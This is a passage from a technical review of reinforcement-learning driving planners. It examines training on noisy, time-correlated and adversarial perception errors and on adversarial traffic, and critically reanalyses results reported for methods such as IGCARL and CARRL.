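The reported episode lengths cast some doubt on the 3% failure rate. According to Turlej, only a collision or the 1,000-step limit ended a test episode. With three failures in 100 episodes, the average length would be at least 970 steps, but the planner trained on time-correlated errors averaged 908 steps on ground truth and 911 with the errors it was trained on. At least ten episodes in the first case and nine in the second must have ended early. Some may have ended for another reason, such as severe speeding, which ended episodes during training.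 If they were all failures, this planner would still do much better than the other two under time-correlated errors, but it would have failed in at least 10% of episodes on ground truth, compared with 3% for the planner trained without errors.

### Six scripted tests

Turlej also put the planners through six short tests. These were deliberately difficult and may have included some situations that no planner could survive. In five of them the car approaches a slower vehicle, and in the last it drives alone on a three-lane road. The table matches the published percentages to the tests in the order the thesis describes them.

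| Error in the test | Trained on ground truth | Trained on independent noise | Trained on time-correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Slow car missing for the first 2 s | 16% | 23% | 6% |
| B. Car's speed listed 20 m/s too high throughout | 41% | 73% | 31% |
| C. New random speed error at each step (standard deviation 10 m/s) | 45% | 30% | 24% |
| D. New random sideways position error at each step (3.5 m) | 26% | 37% | 12% |
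| E. Car repeatedly missing for 0.2 s | 12% | 14% | 6% |
| F. Lane markings missing for single steps | 11% | 6% | 4% |

The planner trained on independent noise did worse than the one trained without errors in four tests, though the difference in test E was tiny. The results of tests D and E are surprising because these tests use errors similar to those the planner trained on. Test D redraws the position error at every step, as the baseline model does, but with larger values. Training on independent noise evidently did not prepare this planner even for stronger noise of the same kind.

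The planner trained on time-correlated errors had the fewest failures in every test, including those with short-lived errors. Its advantage may therefore come less from recognizing persistent errors than from driving more cautiously in general.

In test B, a typical car 40 metres ahead is travelling at 10 m/s, but the list gives its speed as 30 m/s. For a planner driving at 25 m/s, the gap appears to be growing at 5 m/s when it is shrinking at 15 m/s. A planner with memory could detect that the gap had shrunk by 7.5 metres in half a second and infer that the listed speed was wrong. Turlej's planners receive only the current list, so they cannot make this comparison. The 31% failure rate may partly reflect that design, and a planner trained the same way but with memory might do better.

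The failure rates reported for test A, 6%, 16% and 23%, are hard to reconcile with the test's printed settings. The hidden slow car starts about 30 metres ahead, and the gap closes at 15 m/s on average, so the two cars would typically meet just as the hidden car enters the list. With the random variation in the settings, a car holding its speed would hit the hidden car before seeing it in half of the runs if the 30 metres are measured between bumpers, and in about 70% if they are measured between the centres of two cars 4.5 metres long. Even a planner that had been told of the hidden car and braked at its limit of 3.5 m/s² from the start would hit it in more than half of the runs.

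The results would make sense if the 30 metres were the distance at the moment of detection. The policy would then have about two seconds to change lanes, and moving 2 metres sideways takes only one second at 4 m/s². The simulation may also have ignored collisions with the other car while it was hidden. Matching the chart's percentages to the tests in the opposite order would not explain the results, since test A would then have failure rates of 4%, 6% and 11%. The thesis gives no explanation, so the 6% is weak evidence that training protects against a car that enters the list two seconds late.

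### Persistence, quantity and chance

Turlej concludes that plain noise prepares a planner poorly for time-correlated errors. The experiment supports this for the two error models taken as a whole, but the models differ in more than how long their errors persist. The table compares them, using the formula as printed for the time-correlated model's durations.

| | Independent noise | Time-correlated errors |
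|---|---|---|
| Share of time a given vehicle is missing | 10% | about 1.7%, after the initial delay |
| Average detection delay | none | 0.5 s |
| New phantoms per minute | 34.5 | 10.5 |
| Average duration of a phantom | 0.1 s | 2.27 s |
| Share of time with at least one phantom | 5.75% | about 33% |
| Typical speed error at first detection | 1.4 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

How often errors occur cannot explain the result for missed vehicles, because the more harmful time-correlated model hides vehicles much less often. It might explain the result for phantoms, since that model creates fewer of them but they last so long that one is present about a third of the time, and swerving at phantoms was one of the main failures. A fairer comparison would include a planner trained on single-step phantoms that are present just as often. If that planner still failed with lasting phantoms, persistence would be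 the more likely cause.

The planner trained on time-correlated errors also had an advantage in the motorway test, because the test used the same kinds of error as its training. It may even have learned to recognise phantom vehicles by their headings and ignore them. In the printed settings, the headings of real vehicles appear to have no error, while those of phantoms vary with a standard deviation of 0.44 radians, or 25 degrees. About five phantoms in six point more than 5 degrees away from the car's own direction, which a vehicle ahead on a motorway seldom does. This shortcut could fail with a real radar, which might report a phantom aligned with the road. None of the six scripted tests includes a phantom vehicle, so they cannot show whether the planner learned it.

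The smaller differences could be due to chance. When tested with independent noise, the planner trained on time-correlated errors failed in 2% of episodes and the planner trained on independent noise failed in 7%. Turlej calls this significantly better performance, but two equally safe planners tested for 100 episodes each would differ by at least this much about one time in six. The gaps between 3%, 27% and 84% are far too large to explain this way. However, Turlej reports only one trained planner for each condition, and two training runs with the same settings can produce planners of different quality. Removing this uncertainty would require repeating the training several times, not just running more test episodes.

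### Planners trained to expect missing cars

A later experiment found a similar gain from training on persistent errors, but with a larger drawback. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train planners in CARLA to follow two cars, which braked periodically, along 150 metres of straight road. The planner controlled only throttle and brake, and received a coarse overhead image of the road, 4 by 25 pixels in size.

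During training, the simulator erased vehicles from this image: the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, the car behind, or all of them. Each condition, including correct perception, lasted 50 to 400 time steps before the simulator picked another at random. Grabowsky and colleagues then tested the planners for 60 episodes in each condition except the one missing only the car behind, and for another 60 in a random mixture of all the conditions.

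| | Trained on correct perception | Trained with missing cars |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, correct perception | 85% | 70% |
| Finished, random mixture of conditions | 0% | 58% |
| Average distance to the car ahead, correct perception | 23 m | 29 m |
| Average distance to the car ahead, random mixture | 23 m | 38 m |

The planner trained on correct perception always crashed if a car ahead was missing from its perception for the whole episode. Training with missing cars helped a lot when the cars reappeared from time to time, but it raised the completion rate by only 3 percentage points when the nearest car never appeared, and by 10 points when both cars ahead were missing. When all the other vehicles were missing, the retrained planner braked 95% of the time and covered about 46 metres in episodes that lasted, on average, almost until the time limit. It had learned to treat an empty road as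 a sign of faulty perception. That may be sensible in an experiment where there were always two cars ahead, but the car would barely move on a real road that was empty at night.

Grabowsky and colleagues also trained a planner with exact information about which vehicles were missing from its view. It drove faster and kept shorter gaps, which they interpret as adapting better to the situation. But in the random mixture it finished only 33% of episodes, compared with 58% for the planner without this information. With correct perception, it finished 60%, compared with 70%. Accurate information about missing vehicles should not make the best possible planner worse, so the planner probably didn't learn to use it well. Grabowsky and colleagues, too, describe only one planner for each condition.

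Information about uncertainty worked better in an earlier study of imitation learning. In *Driving Through Ghosts*, Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) trained a planner to copy expert drivers from an overhead map showing the perception system's confidence in each object. Phantoms are a particular problem in imitation learning because the expert drives straight through objects that appear in the planner's input. In CARLA, the map of probabilities let the planner get past phantoms that would otherwise have caused a crash or excessive caution. A planner trained by reinforcement learning has no expert to copy, so it has to learn by trial and error that driving on is safe.

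### Plain noise in other experiments

Several earlier studies found plain noise more useful than Turlej did, usually in easier tests. *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) took a planner that had already learned to enter a roundabout and continued its training with Gaussian errors in the position, size and orientation of other vehicles. The simulator also varied the paths of moving vehicles. In this noisy environment, the share of runs that ended in a crash fell from 4.3% to 2.1%, and the share that ran out of time fell from 5.8% to 1.2%. Some of the gain may come from the additional training itself, which the comparison planner did not receive.

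*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data* (2020) trained ten planners, which better shows how much results vary between training runs. During training, the planners' sensing errors were equally likely to take any value up to a fixed maximum. When the tests increased that maximum, the planners' reward changed little until the errors were more than seven times as large as in training. The tests did not include missing or phantom vehicles, and they compared levels of noise rather than planners trained with and without noise.

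A claim of robustness to noise also depends heavily on how large the noise is. The position errors in *Integrated Decision and Control* (2021) had a standard deviation of at most 10 centimetres, about a tenth of that in Turlej's baseline model. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Strategy for Surrounding Vehicles-Based Lane-Keeping Control* used position noise with a variance of 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of about 30 centimetres if the unit is square metres. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) used much larger errors, up to 10% of the distance to each vehicle, and reported no collisions in 100 one-minute runs. But hand-written safety rules assisted that planner, so the result cannot be attributed to its training alone.

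The strongest evidence for simple error models comes from a test in a second, more realistic simulator. *Closing the Modelling Gap*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, examined how planners trained in *WiseMove*, a fast two-dimensional simulator, performed in a slower three-dimensional one that reproduced a real car's software. Perception errors accounted for more of the loss in performance than any other difference between the simulators. *Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a journal article on the same work, reports that modelling those errors even naively during training produced a planner that outperformed a rule-based one. This is consistent with Turlej's results, since Turlej's planner also gained a good deal from plain noise, and the comparison here is with a rule-based planner rather than one trained on persistent errors.

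### The price of randomization

Training with random disturbances can also lower a planner's score when nothing goes wrong. *DriveZero* (2026) trained planners in traffic where copies of the same planner drove up to ten of the other vehicles. One version trained with gaps in its record of the past, noise in the car's motion, and sudden braking by the vehicle in front. That version averaged 92.29 points over six driving evaluations, against 93.11 for the version trained without these disturbances. The difference is small and may be due to chance, and the comparison did not measure how either planner copes with faulty perception.

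Work on randomizing vehicle dynamics, such as tyre grip, has found a similar drawback. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that stronger randomization made a racing car drive more conservatively, because a single policy had to suit every variant of the car, and that too much randomization reduced performance.

A policy that scores lower in simulation can still work better on a real vehicle. In *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025), a planner trained without random disturbances to the car's motion completed 80% of simulated trials, compared with 75% for one trained with the full set of randomizations. Only the planner trained with the full set worked on the real vehicle.

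## Training against worst-case input errors

Training on random errors weights each error by how often it occurs, so a planner may not learn to guard against a rare error even if it causes a crash. Worst-case training removes this weighting because an observation adversary can produce the same error at every opportunity, and the planner receives the full penalty for each crash. Schott and colleagues see this as a way to narrow the gap between simulation and the road, because it trains the planner on disturbances that ordinary simulated driving rarely produces. But the learning algorithm still has to find a policy that withstands the adversary and drives at a useful speed.

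### The minimax problem

Let s be the true state, written as a list of numbers. The adversary adds a change δ, and the planner chooses its action from s + δ. The road itself stays the same, so the reward and the next state depend on s and on the action. Training looks for the policy π that solves

max_π min_ν E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where ν is the adversary's rule for choosing δ in each state, and no entry of δ may be larger than ε in either direction. The minimum comes second because the adversary responds to the policy. It looks for the weaknesses of this particular planner, and the planner has to do as well as it can against an opponent that knows them.

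Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The next oncoming vehicle is 40 metres away and travelling at 15 m/s, so it will arrive in 2.7 seconds. If the bound allows position errors of up to 10 metres, the adversary can make the vehicle appear 50 metres away, which lengthens the apparent gap to 3.3 seconds. If the car needs three seconds to cross, the planner would start the turn, and the car might be hit.

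If a planner solved the minimax problem exactly, its average reward under any error within the bound would be at least as high as under the worst-case errors. This would hold even for errors that persist or drift, and no one would have to model how long they last. In practice, the planner and the adversary are both neural networks that learn by trial and error, and neither reliably reaches its optimum.

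### How an adversary finds a harmful change

An adversary cannot try every combination of changes to 26 inputs, so it can use the planner's gradient, which gives the rate at which the planner's output changes as each input increases. To make the planner accelerate more, the adversary raises a reported distance if a larger value causes acceleration, and lowers a reported speed if a higher value causes braking.

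The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step, moving every input by ε in the more harmful direction. The basic iterative method takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, because the gradient at the true state may no longer be accurate once the inputs have moved. When the aim is to provoke a particular action u, each step is

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇‖u − π(s + δ)‖²), −ε, ε)

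Here α is the step size, ∇ is the gradient with respect to δ, and clip cuts any entry that exceeds the bound back to ε.

Worst-case input changes shift the planner's output far more than random changes within the same bound because their effects all add up in the same direction. Suppose the planner is equally sensitive to each of 26 inputs. An adversary that moves them all by ε shifts the output 26 times as much as moving one input by ε would. If each input instead moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, most of the effects cancel, and the shift is typically only about three times as large as for one input moved by ε. A planner can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail against an adversary with the same bound.

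### Earlier methods

The usual training procedure comes from robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. It alternates between training the planner for a few updates with the adversary fixed and training the adversary with the planner fixed. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied it to lane keeping and lane changing on an empty three-lane road. The adversary disturbed the steering and acceleration by up to 20% of the maximum but did not alter the planner's observations.

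*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations (2020)* moved the adversary to the input and formalized the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In this setting, there may be no single policy that does best against its worst adversary from every state, because the same observation can come from two states, and an action that suits one may be harmful in the other. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary (2021)* trained the adversary by reinforcement learning as well. When the policy is held fixed, finding the most harmful sequence of changes to its observations is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so the adversary can learn to do less damage now to cause more later.

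*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in a journal in 2021, describes a certified method that doesn't use an adversary in training. It starts from a network that has already learned Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. While driving, it calculates a lower bound on this estimate for each action, over all true states within ε of the observed one, and takes the action with the highest lower bound. In the left-turn example, if the list gives a distance of 40 metres, the method would evaluate "go" at the least favourable distance between 30 and 50 metres. The certificate applies to the network's estimates, so the method can certify a bad choice if the network has learned that a dangerous crossing is safe. The method is called CARRL, a name it shares with the unrelated 2026 method described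 below.

*Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) combines an observation adversary with a safety mask. The mask blocks actions such as accelerating when the gap to the car ahead is below a calculated minimum. As the paper describes it, the mask receives the true state, while the planner receives the altered one. A real car has only the output of its perception system, including any errors, so an error that placed the car ahead too far away would make the mask overestimate the gap too.

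### Zero-sum and general-sum opponents

In a zero-sum game, the adversary's reward is the planner's reward with the sign reversed. This fits the minimax formula, but in driving it can lead the adversary to cause harmless changes. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) studied attacks on planners making a left turn. At each step, the planners earn the car's speed divided by 15 m/s, and a collision subtracts one point and ends the episode. The researchers warn that a zero-sum adversary may concentrate on slowing the car.

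A zero-sum adversary that could either cause a crash or keep the car stationary from the start would keep it stationary, because the planner would lose more points. At 13 m/s, a planner earns about 0.87 points per step, or 26 over a full episode of 30 steps. If it crashes just after the middle of the episode, it loses about 12 points, mostly from the steps it can no longer drive. If it never moves, it loses all 26.

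The adversary used by He and colleagues has a related weakness. On the input side, it perturbs what the planner receives to change the planner's action probabilities as much as possible. Making the planner slow down instead of keeping its speed counts as a large change, even though slowing down may be harmless on an empty road.

Ma and colleagues found three further problems with zero-sum training. Some planners became too cautious, some never recovered from failures early in training, and some adapted to an adversary that always used the largest disturbance allowed, then did poorly against other adversaries. They gave the adversary extra reward for staying below the maximum, so that it would use small disturbances while the planner was still weak. They also trained each side against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of only the latest version. The planner trained with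 both changes never left the road, even when a new adversary was trained against it. In tests with altered vehicle dynamics, most of the other adversarially trained planners were less efficient and less safe than the planner trained without an adversary.

In a general-sum game, the two players' rewards need not sum to zero. In the two most recent methods for the left turn, IGCARL and CARRL, the adversary earns a point for a collision and nothing otherwise. This directs it towards crashes but gives it little to learn from once crashes become rare. A low collision rate may then mean either that the planner is strong or that the adversary has stopped improving.

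### IGCARL

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning (IGCARL). Its adversary can attack at every step. The adversary learns with SAC to choose an acceleration to induce in the planner, such as speeding up as another vehicle approaches, and the iterative gradient method then searches for a change in the input that produces it. The plus sign in the paper's gradient step is probably a misprint, because it would push the planner away from the chosen acceleration.

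The planner learns under two constraints. The first requires the actions it would take on the true input to have an average collision probability below 0.01, as estimated by the adversary's network. This is meant to stop the planner from becoming so used to altered inputs that it drives badly on correct ones. The second limits the average squared difference between its actions on the true and altered inputs, also to 0.01. Each constraint has a penalty weight that rises while the planner violates it and falls once it complies.

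The test runs in SUMO, a traffic simulator, at a junction without traffic lights. The planner controls only the car's acceleration, between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². The main comparison is with DARRL, an earlier method whose adversary looks for the most harmful change one step at a time. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Perturbation bound ε | PPO | SAC | DARRL | IGCARL |
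|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 1.50% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 58.70% | 0.60% | 2.50% | 4.00% |
| 0.03 | 96.50% | 64.62% | 42.75% | 25.50% |
| 0.05 | 99.00% | 93.50% | 31.83% | 12.83% |

IGCARL has far fewer collisions than the others at the two larger bounds. At a bound of 0.01, it has more collisions than SAC, which wasn't trained against attacks, but the difference is within the variation between training runs.

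The fall from 25.50% to 12.83% as the bound rises is odd. Every change allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, so the strongest possible adversary would do at least as much damage to the same planner with the larger bound. The paper does not say whether a different planner was trained for each bound. If so, the rows do not show how growing errors affect a single planner. If the planner was the same, the test adversary at 0.05 was well short of the worst case.

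Fan and colleagues also tested random noise, drawing altered inputs from a sphere of radius 0.05 around the true ones. IGCARL's action shifted by at most 0.15, while DARRL's shifted by more than 0.2 in a few cases. These shifts are probably fractions of the maximum acceleration. The paper gives a change from −5 to −6 m/s² as an example of an acceptable shift, which would far exceed its limit on differences if that limit were in m/s². If so, 0.15 is about 1.1 m/s².

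This disturbance is much weaker than the adversary's, although both use the number 0.05. On an ordinary sphere, 0.05 is the length of the whole change, so a typical one of the 26 inputs moves by only about 0.01. The adversary can move every input by 0.05 and choose each direction. The noise test also measured shifts in acceleration rather than crashes, and a planner can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In Fan and colleagues' results, TD3, another standard algorithm, reacted least to small input changes among the planners compared with IGCARL, but it crashed in 76.50% of episodes under attack at 0.05.

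### CARRL

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, from an overlapping group of researchers, starts from the observation that driving is dangerous only at certain moments. Its method, CARRL, or criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning, therefore allows the adversary only five attacks in an episode of up to 30 steps. At each step, the following happens:

1. The planner works out the acceleration it would choose from the true input.
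2. The adversary receives the true input, that acceleration and the number of attacks it has left. It decides whether to attack, and which acceleration to provoke.
3. If it attacks, 50 gradient steps search for a change within ε that brings the planner's output as close as possible to that acceleration.
4. The planner acts on the altered input, and the simulator moves the traffic on from the true state.
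5. The adversary earns one point if the car crashes.

The adversary learns with PPO and has separate outputs for when to attack and what acceleration to use. It does not attack in at least 25 of the 30 steps in a full episode, and at those steps the acceleration it picked has no effect. Standard PPO would still adjust that choice based on what happened next, even though the acceleration did not cause it. CARRL updates the acceleration output only at steps with an attack.

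The planner learns with SAC from stored experience, but the attack limit makes attacked steps scarce. In full-length episodes, they are at most a sixth of the total, so a random batch of 64 would contain at most about 11 on average. To give the planner more practice with attacks, CARRL keeps attacked and ordinary steps in separate replay buffers and takes 32 from each.

A further constraint limits how far an attack may shift the planner's choice of action. SAC gives a probability distribution over accelerations, and CARRL uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the distributions for the true and altered inputs differ. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and its average must stay below 0.1. Two bell curves of equal width have a divergence of 0.1 when their centres are about 0.45 standard deviations apart. The constraint applies only to attacked steps,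 because the two inputs are the same at all other steps.

Training alternates between the planner and the adversary, as in the method of Pinto and colleagues. The printed equations depart from the minimax problem in one way. The planner estimates future value as if it will see the true state at the next step, so its estimates don't fully account for attacks on successive steps.

### Results in the left turn

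CARRL's test uses the same kind of junction as IGCARL's. SAC_Lag in the table is SAC with an added safety constraint but no training against attacks.

| | PPO | SAC_Lag | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, no attack | 0% | 3.67% | 18.33% | 0% |
| Collisions, ε = 0.03 | 82.17% | 31.83% | 51.83% | 3.67% |
| Collisions, ε = 0.05 | 87.33% | 50.50% | 57.83% | 4.40% |
| Collisions, ε = 0.07 | 90.00% | 61.33% | 65.17% | 38.67% |
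| Mean speed, no attack | 12.97 m/s | 12.68 m/s | 12.73 m/s | 10.98 m/s |

When input errors are limited to 0.05, five well-timed attacks rarely make CARRL crash, though they make PPO fail in most episodes. Raising the limit to 0.07 multiplies CARRL's collision rate by almost nine, so a developer who underestimated the size of real errors by about a third could lose most of the benefit.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* also removed the limit of five and let the adversary attack at every step. Compared with a version trained against such continuous attacks, CARRL had a collision rate 26.83 percentage points lower, but its success rate was 6.5 points lower. An episode succeeds only if the car completes the turn, so the share of episodes in which CARRL ran out of time without crashing or finishing must have been about 33 points higher, which accounts for some of its advantage in collision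 rate.

The version trained on continuous attacks did worse than CARRL even in tests without attacks. The paper attributes this to the version having received too few correct inputs in training to learn normal driving. The comparison supports limiting the number of attacks but does not show that five is the best limit.

The traffic tests changed the probability that a new vehicle arrives in a given second from 0.5 in training to 0.3 or 0.7. In lighter traffic, CARRL's success rate under attack was 26.5 to 41.5 points above the best alternative. In heavier traffic, it was close to 100% at a bound of 0.03 and still above 50% at 0.07, where most of the other planners almost always failed. Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on IGCARL, which kept a lead of about 10% over DARRL at a bound of 0.05. Both tests show that the protection holds when traffic changes, but they used the same kind of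 errors as in training.

The published numbers raise some doubts about how much testing was done. The CARRL paper describes five training runs per method, with 500 test episodes per run. An average over these 2,500 episodes must be a multiple of 0.04%, which rules out both 3.67% and 38.67%. Three runs of 200 episodes could give both figures. Also, at 0.07, SAC_Lag's success rate is the same as CARRL's collision rate, and its collision rate is the same as CARRL's success rate. The reported spreads match too, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

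The two papers report quite different results for the other methods. Without attacks, DARRL crashed in 1.50% of episodes in the IGCARL paper and 18.33% in the CARRL paper, while plain SAC crashed in 0% and 10.83%, respectively. Both papers use the same junction and speed limit, so the difference probably comes from how well each paper's runs trained. CARRL's lead at 0.03 and 0.05 is too large to be explained by this difference, but the exact margins are unreliable. The CARRL paper does not compare CARRL with IGCARL.

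### The strength of the test adversary

A planner's collision rate under attack depends as much on the attacker as on the planner. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested policies for simulated robots against six kinds of attack. An ordinary policy for a two-legged walker scored 4,662 points without interference and 4,507 under one attack, which made it look almost immune. It scored 336 under another attack with the same bound.

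The most demanding test freezes the finished planner and trains a new adversary against it until the adversary stops improving. Ma and colleagues did this in 2019, and *Less is More* trained a separate adversary against each planner it attacked. The CARRL paper does not say whether its test adversary was retrained for each planner. Its gradient steps use the gradients of the planner under test, so the changes to the input are always tailored to that planner, but the decisions about when to attack and which acceleration to provoke may not be.

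How this affects the result depends on which planner the adversary trained against. If it trained alongside CARRL's planner, it would probably be a stronger opponent for CARRL than for the other methods, so the comparison would understate CARRL's lead. If it trained against some other planner, CARRL's 4.40% could be too low, because a new adversary might find weaknesses that this one did not exploit.

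### The price in speed

Without attacks, CARRL's planner is 15% slower than PPO, and neither crashes. IGCARL's reported speed is 12.57 m/s, about 4% below the 13.12 m/s of SAC_Lag, the fastest method in the IGCARL paper's test, although the paper gives the difference as 2.5%. Amiri's *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* reports only a minor loss of normal performance on a lane-keeping task and over 80% fewer safety violations than strong alternatives.

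The drop in performance without attacks can be much larger outside driving. Li and colleagues compared ordinary and worst-case training on four simulated robots. Worst-case training raised the score under the most damaging attack every time, but it lowered the score without attacks by 32% to 72%.

Some of this loss is unavoidable if the errors are large enough. Suppose a list gives the distance to an oncoming vehicle as 40 metres, and the error may be up to 10 metres. A planner that must be safe against every such error has to drive as if the vehicle were 30 metres away. It will pass up some gaps it could have used, and it cannot tell which ones. CARRL's limit on shifts in action has a similar effect. If the planner must respond almost identically to 30 and 40 metres when an adversary causes the difference, it must also do so when the difference is real.

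Another part of the performance loss may come from the learning algorithm. Li and colleagues analyse a case in which the adversary can make only changes that leave the best action the same. In this case, some policy is optimal both with and without attacks, so robustness need not reduce performance. In their experiments, training still settled on worse policies. They argue that the strongest adversaries trap training at policies that any small change would make worse, even though a much better policy exists further away.

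A planner at a junction could fall into such a trap by learning to wait, which is safe from almost any attack. To do better, it has to learn to cross, but under a strong adversary its first attempts would end in crashes, and training would push it back to waiting. Li and colleagues address this by varying the adversary's strength during training, which improved scores both with and without attacks. Ma and colleagues' reward for small disturbances and CARRL's limit of five attacks do something similar.

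The left-turn experiments cannot separate these causes or show how much of CARRL's protection comes from driving more slowly. At 11 m/s, a car needs about 28% less distance to brake than at 13 m/s, however its planner was trained. A useful comparison would be a planner trained without attacks but with a collision penalty heavy enough that it also averaged about 11 m/s. If it crashed much more often than CARRL under attack, the difference would be due to adversarial training rather than lower speed.

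### What epsilon means on the road

The adversary's 26 inputs describe the car's own speed and heading, and four values for each of the six nearest vehicles within 200 metres: distance, direction, speed and direction of travel. The same bound of 0.05 applies to all of them, although they have different units. Developers often divide each input by its largest value before giving it to a network, but neither the CARRL paper nor the IGCARL paper specifies whether it does so, and nor does *Less is More*, which uses the same kind of input. The table shows how much difference this scaling makes. Its last column assumes that distances are divided by 200 metres, speeds by 15 m/s and angles by 180 degrees.

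| Input | ε = 0.05 without scaling | ε = 0.05 with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 5 cm | 10 m |
| Speed | 0.05 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| Angle | 2.9° | 9° |

Without scaling, the experiment would reveal little about perception, since even good sensors misjudge the distance to a moving car by more than 5 centimetres. With scaling, the distance errors would be much larger than those in Turlej's model, which start at about 1.2 metres. An error of 9 degrees in the direction of a car 50 metres away would also shift its perceived position sideways by almost 8 metres, about two lanes.

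PPO's results make scaling more likely. PPO crashed in 82% of episodes at a bound of 0.03, which without scaling would mean that errors of 3 centimetres, 0.03 m/s and less than 2 degrees were enough to cause crashes. This is not conclusive, because neural networks can be brittle. Scaling would also change how to interpret the lost speed. Possible errors of 10 metres justify some extra caution at a junction, but errors of 5 centimetres would not justify driving 15% slower.

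If the inputs are scaled, the adversary's errors are harsher than real ones. They can change all 26 numbers at once, including the car's own speed, which the car usually measures well. They can come at the worst moment and jump by 10 metres from one step to the next, a jump that a tracker would normally smooth out. A planner that withstands these errors should also withstand most ordinary inaccuracies of the same size.

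These errors are mostly too small to represent a missed vehicle. If an empty place in the list is recorded as a vehicle at the maximum distance of 200 metres, the adversary would have to change a car's scaled distance by 0.9 to hide it at 20 metres, almost 13 times the largest bound tested, 0.07. At that bound, it could hide only cars more than 186 metres away, which hardly matter at a junction. If an empty place contains zeros instead, it could hide a car only if the car were within 14 metres and almost stationary, with both its angles close to zero. The same limits apply to adding a car that isn't there.

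Raising the bound to 0.9 would not solve this, because the adversary could then move every vehicle almost anywhere, and the input would be of little use to the planner. A more practical adversary would choose which vehicle to delete and for how long, with limits on the number and length of deletions instead of on how much the values change. CARRL already limits the number of attacks to five, but those attacks only alter values. CARRL's slower driving may still help when a car appears late, because the planner has more time to brake. Neither the CARRL nor the IGCARL experiments tested this by removing a vehicle from the list.

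## Training against dangerous traffic

Unlike an observation adversary, a traffic adversary does not expose the planner to faulty input. Training against traffic adversaries could still help indirectly with imperfect perception if the planner learns to keep longer gaps and brake sooner.

### Building a traffic adversary

According to *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026), researchers build traffic adversaries mainly by optimizing trajectories, training an opponent with reinforcement learning, or using a generative model of traffic.

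Trajectory optimization starts with an existing drive and gradually adjusts another vehicle's path towards a collision. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a method called SCENGE. A language model first writes a basic threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. The simulator adds ten background vehicles, and an optimizer adjusts the paths of the four that matter most. It moves them closer to the planner's car and into the line of sight between the car and the threat, while penalizing jerky movement. The printed objective has its signs reversed, since maximizing it would push the vehicles away and make their movement jerkier.

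A learned opponent drives the other car step by step and earns a reward when the planner does badly. Unlike a car on a fixed path, it can respond to what the planner does.

Researchers can train a generative model on recorded traffic, then steer it to produce dangerous situations. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) first picks the time, angle and speed of a collision with the recorded car. A network then predicts the other vehicle's motion in reverse, half a second at a time, from the crash back to the start of the scene. In a test on 500 recorded scenes, every attack hit the recorded car, compared with 47% to 58% of attacks by three earlier methods.

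An adversary that only seeks crashes may drive in ways no real vehicle would, so each method limits it. SCENGE bases its threats on traffic regulations, driving-test questions and a list of common pre-crash situations. Thirty licensed drivers watched videos of its scenarios and rated their plausibility 4.8 out of 5. Adv-BMT rejects vehicles that mostly wait at the crash site, and paths that turn by more than 0.8 radians per metre. That limit still allows a turning radius of 1.25 metres, although an ordinary car needs about 5, so it rejects only turns far tighter than a car can make. In a comparison with earlier methods, 39% of Adv-BMT's attackers also hit other traffic, a higher share than for any of the others.

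### The adversarial world model

*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) combines a generative model with a learned opponent. It starts with an existing planner, Plan-R1, and a world model, which is a network that predicts how the surrounding traffic will move. Both networks choose each vehicle's next movement from a fixed set of short movements, based on the current state of the scene. Together they produce traffic in which every vehicle responds to the others.

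To turn the world model into an adversary, Nie and colleagues give each vehicle a role, either background or attacker. Attackers learn to lower the planner's score, which rewards progress and penalizes faults such as collisions and leaving the road. At most two vehicles may attack in a scene, and the system chooses them as follows:

1. It runs the scene with every vehicle in the background role and shortlists those that could become a realistic threat.
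2. One network picks the main attacker.
3. Another picks the most promising partner.
4. A third estimates the probability that the partner would make the attack more damaging, and adds it only if that probability is high enough.

When two cars attack together, the training method has to work out how much each contributed. It replays the scene with one attacker, or both, switched back to normal driving. Attacker i then receives the credit

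ω₁[U(without i) − U(both)] + ω₂[U(neither) − U(both)]

where U is the planner's score and ω₁ and ω₂ are weights. Suppose the planner scores 1.0 with no attack, 0.5 when only car A attacks, 0.9 when only car B does, and 0.4 when both do. Car A's own contribution is 0.5 and car B's is 0.1, while their joint contribution is 0.6. The joint term keeps a useful helper from losing its credit because it does little harm alone.

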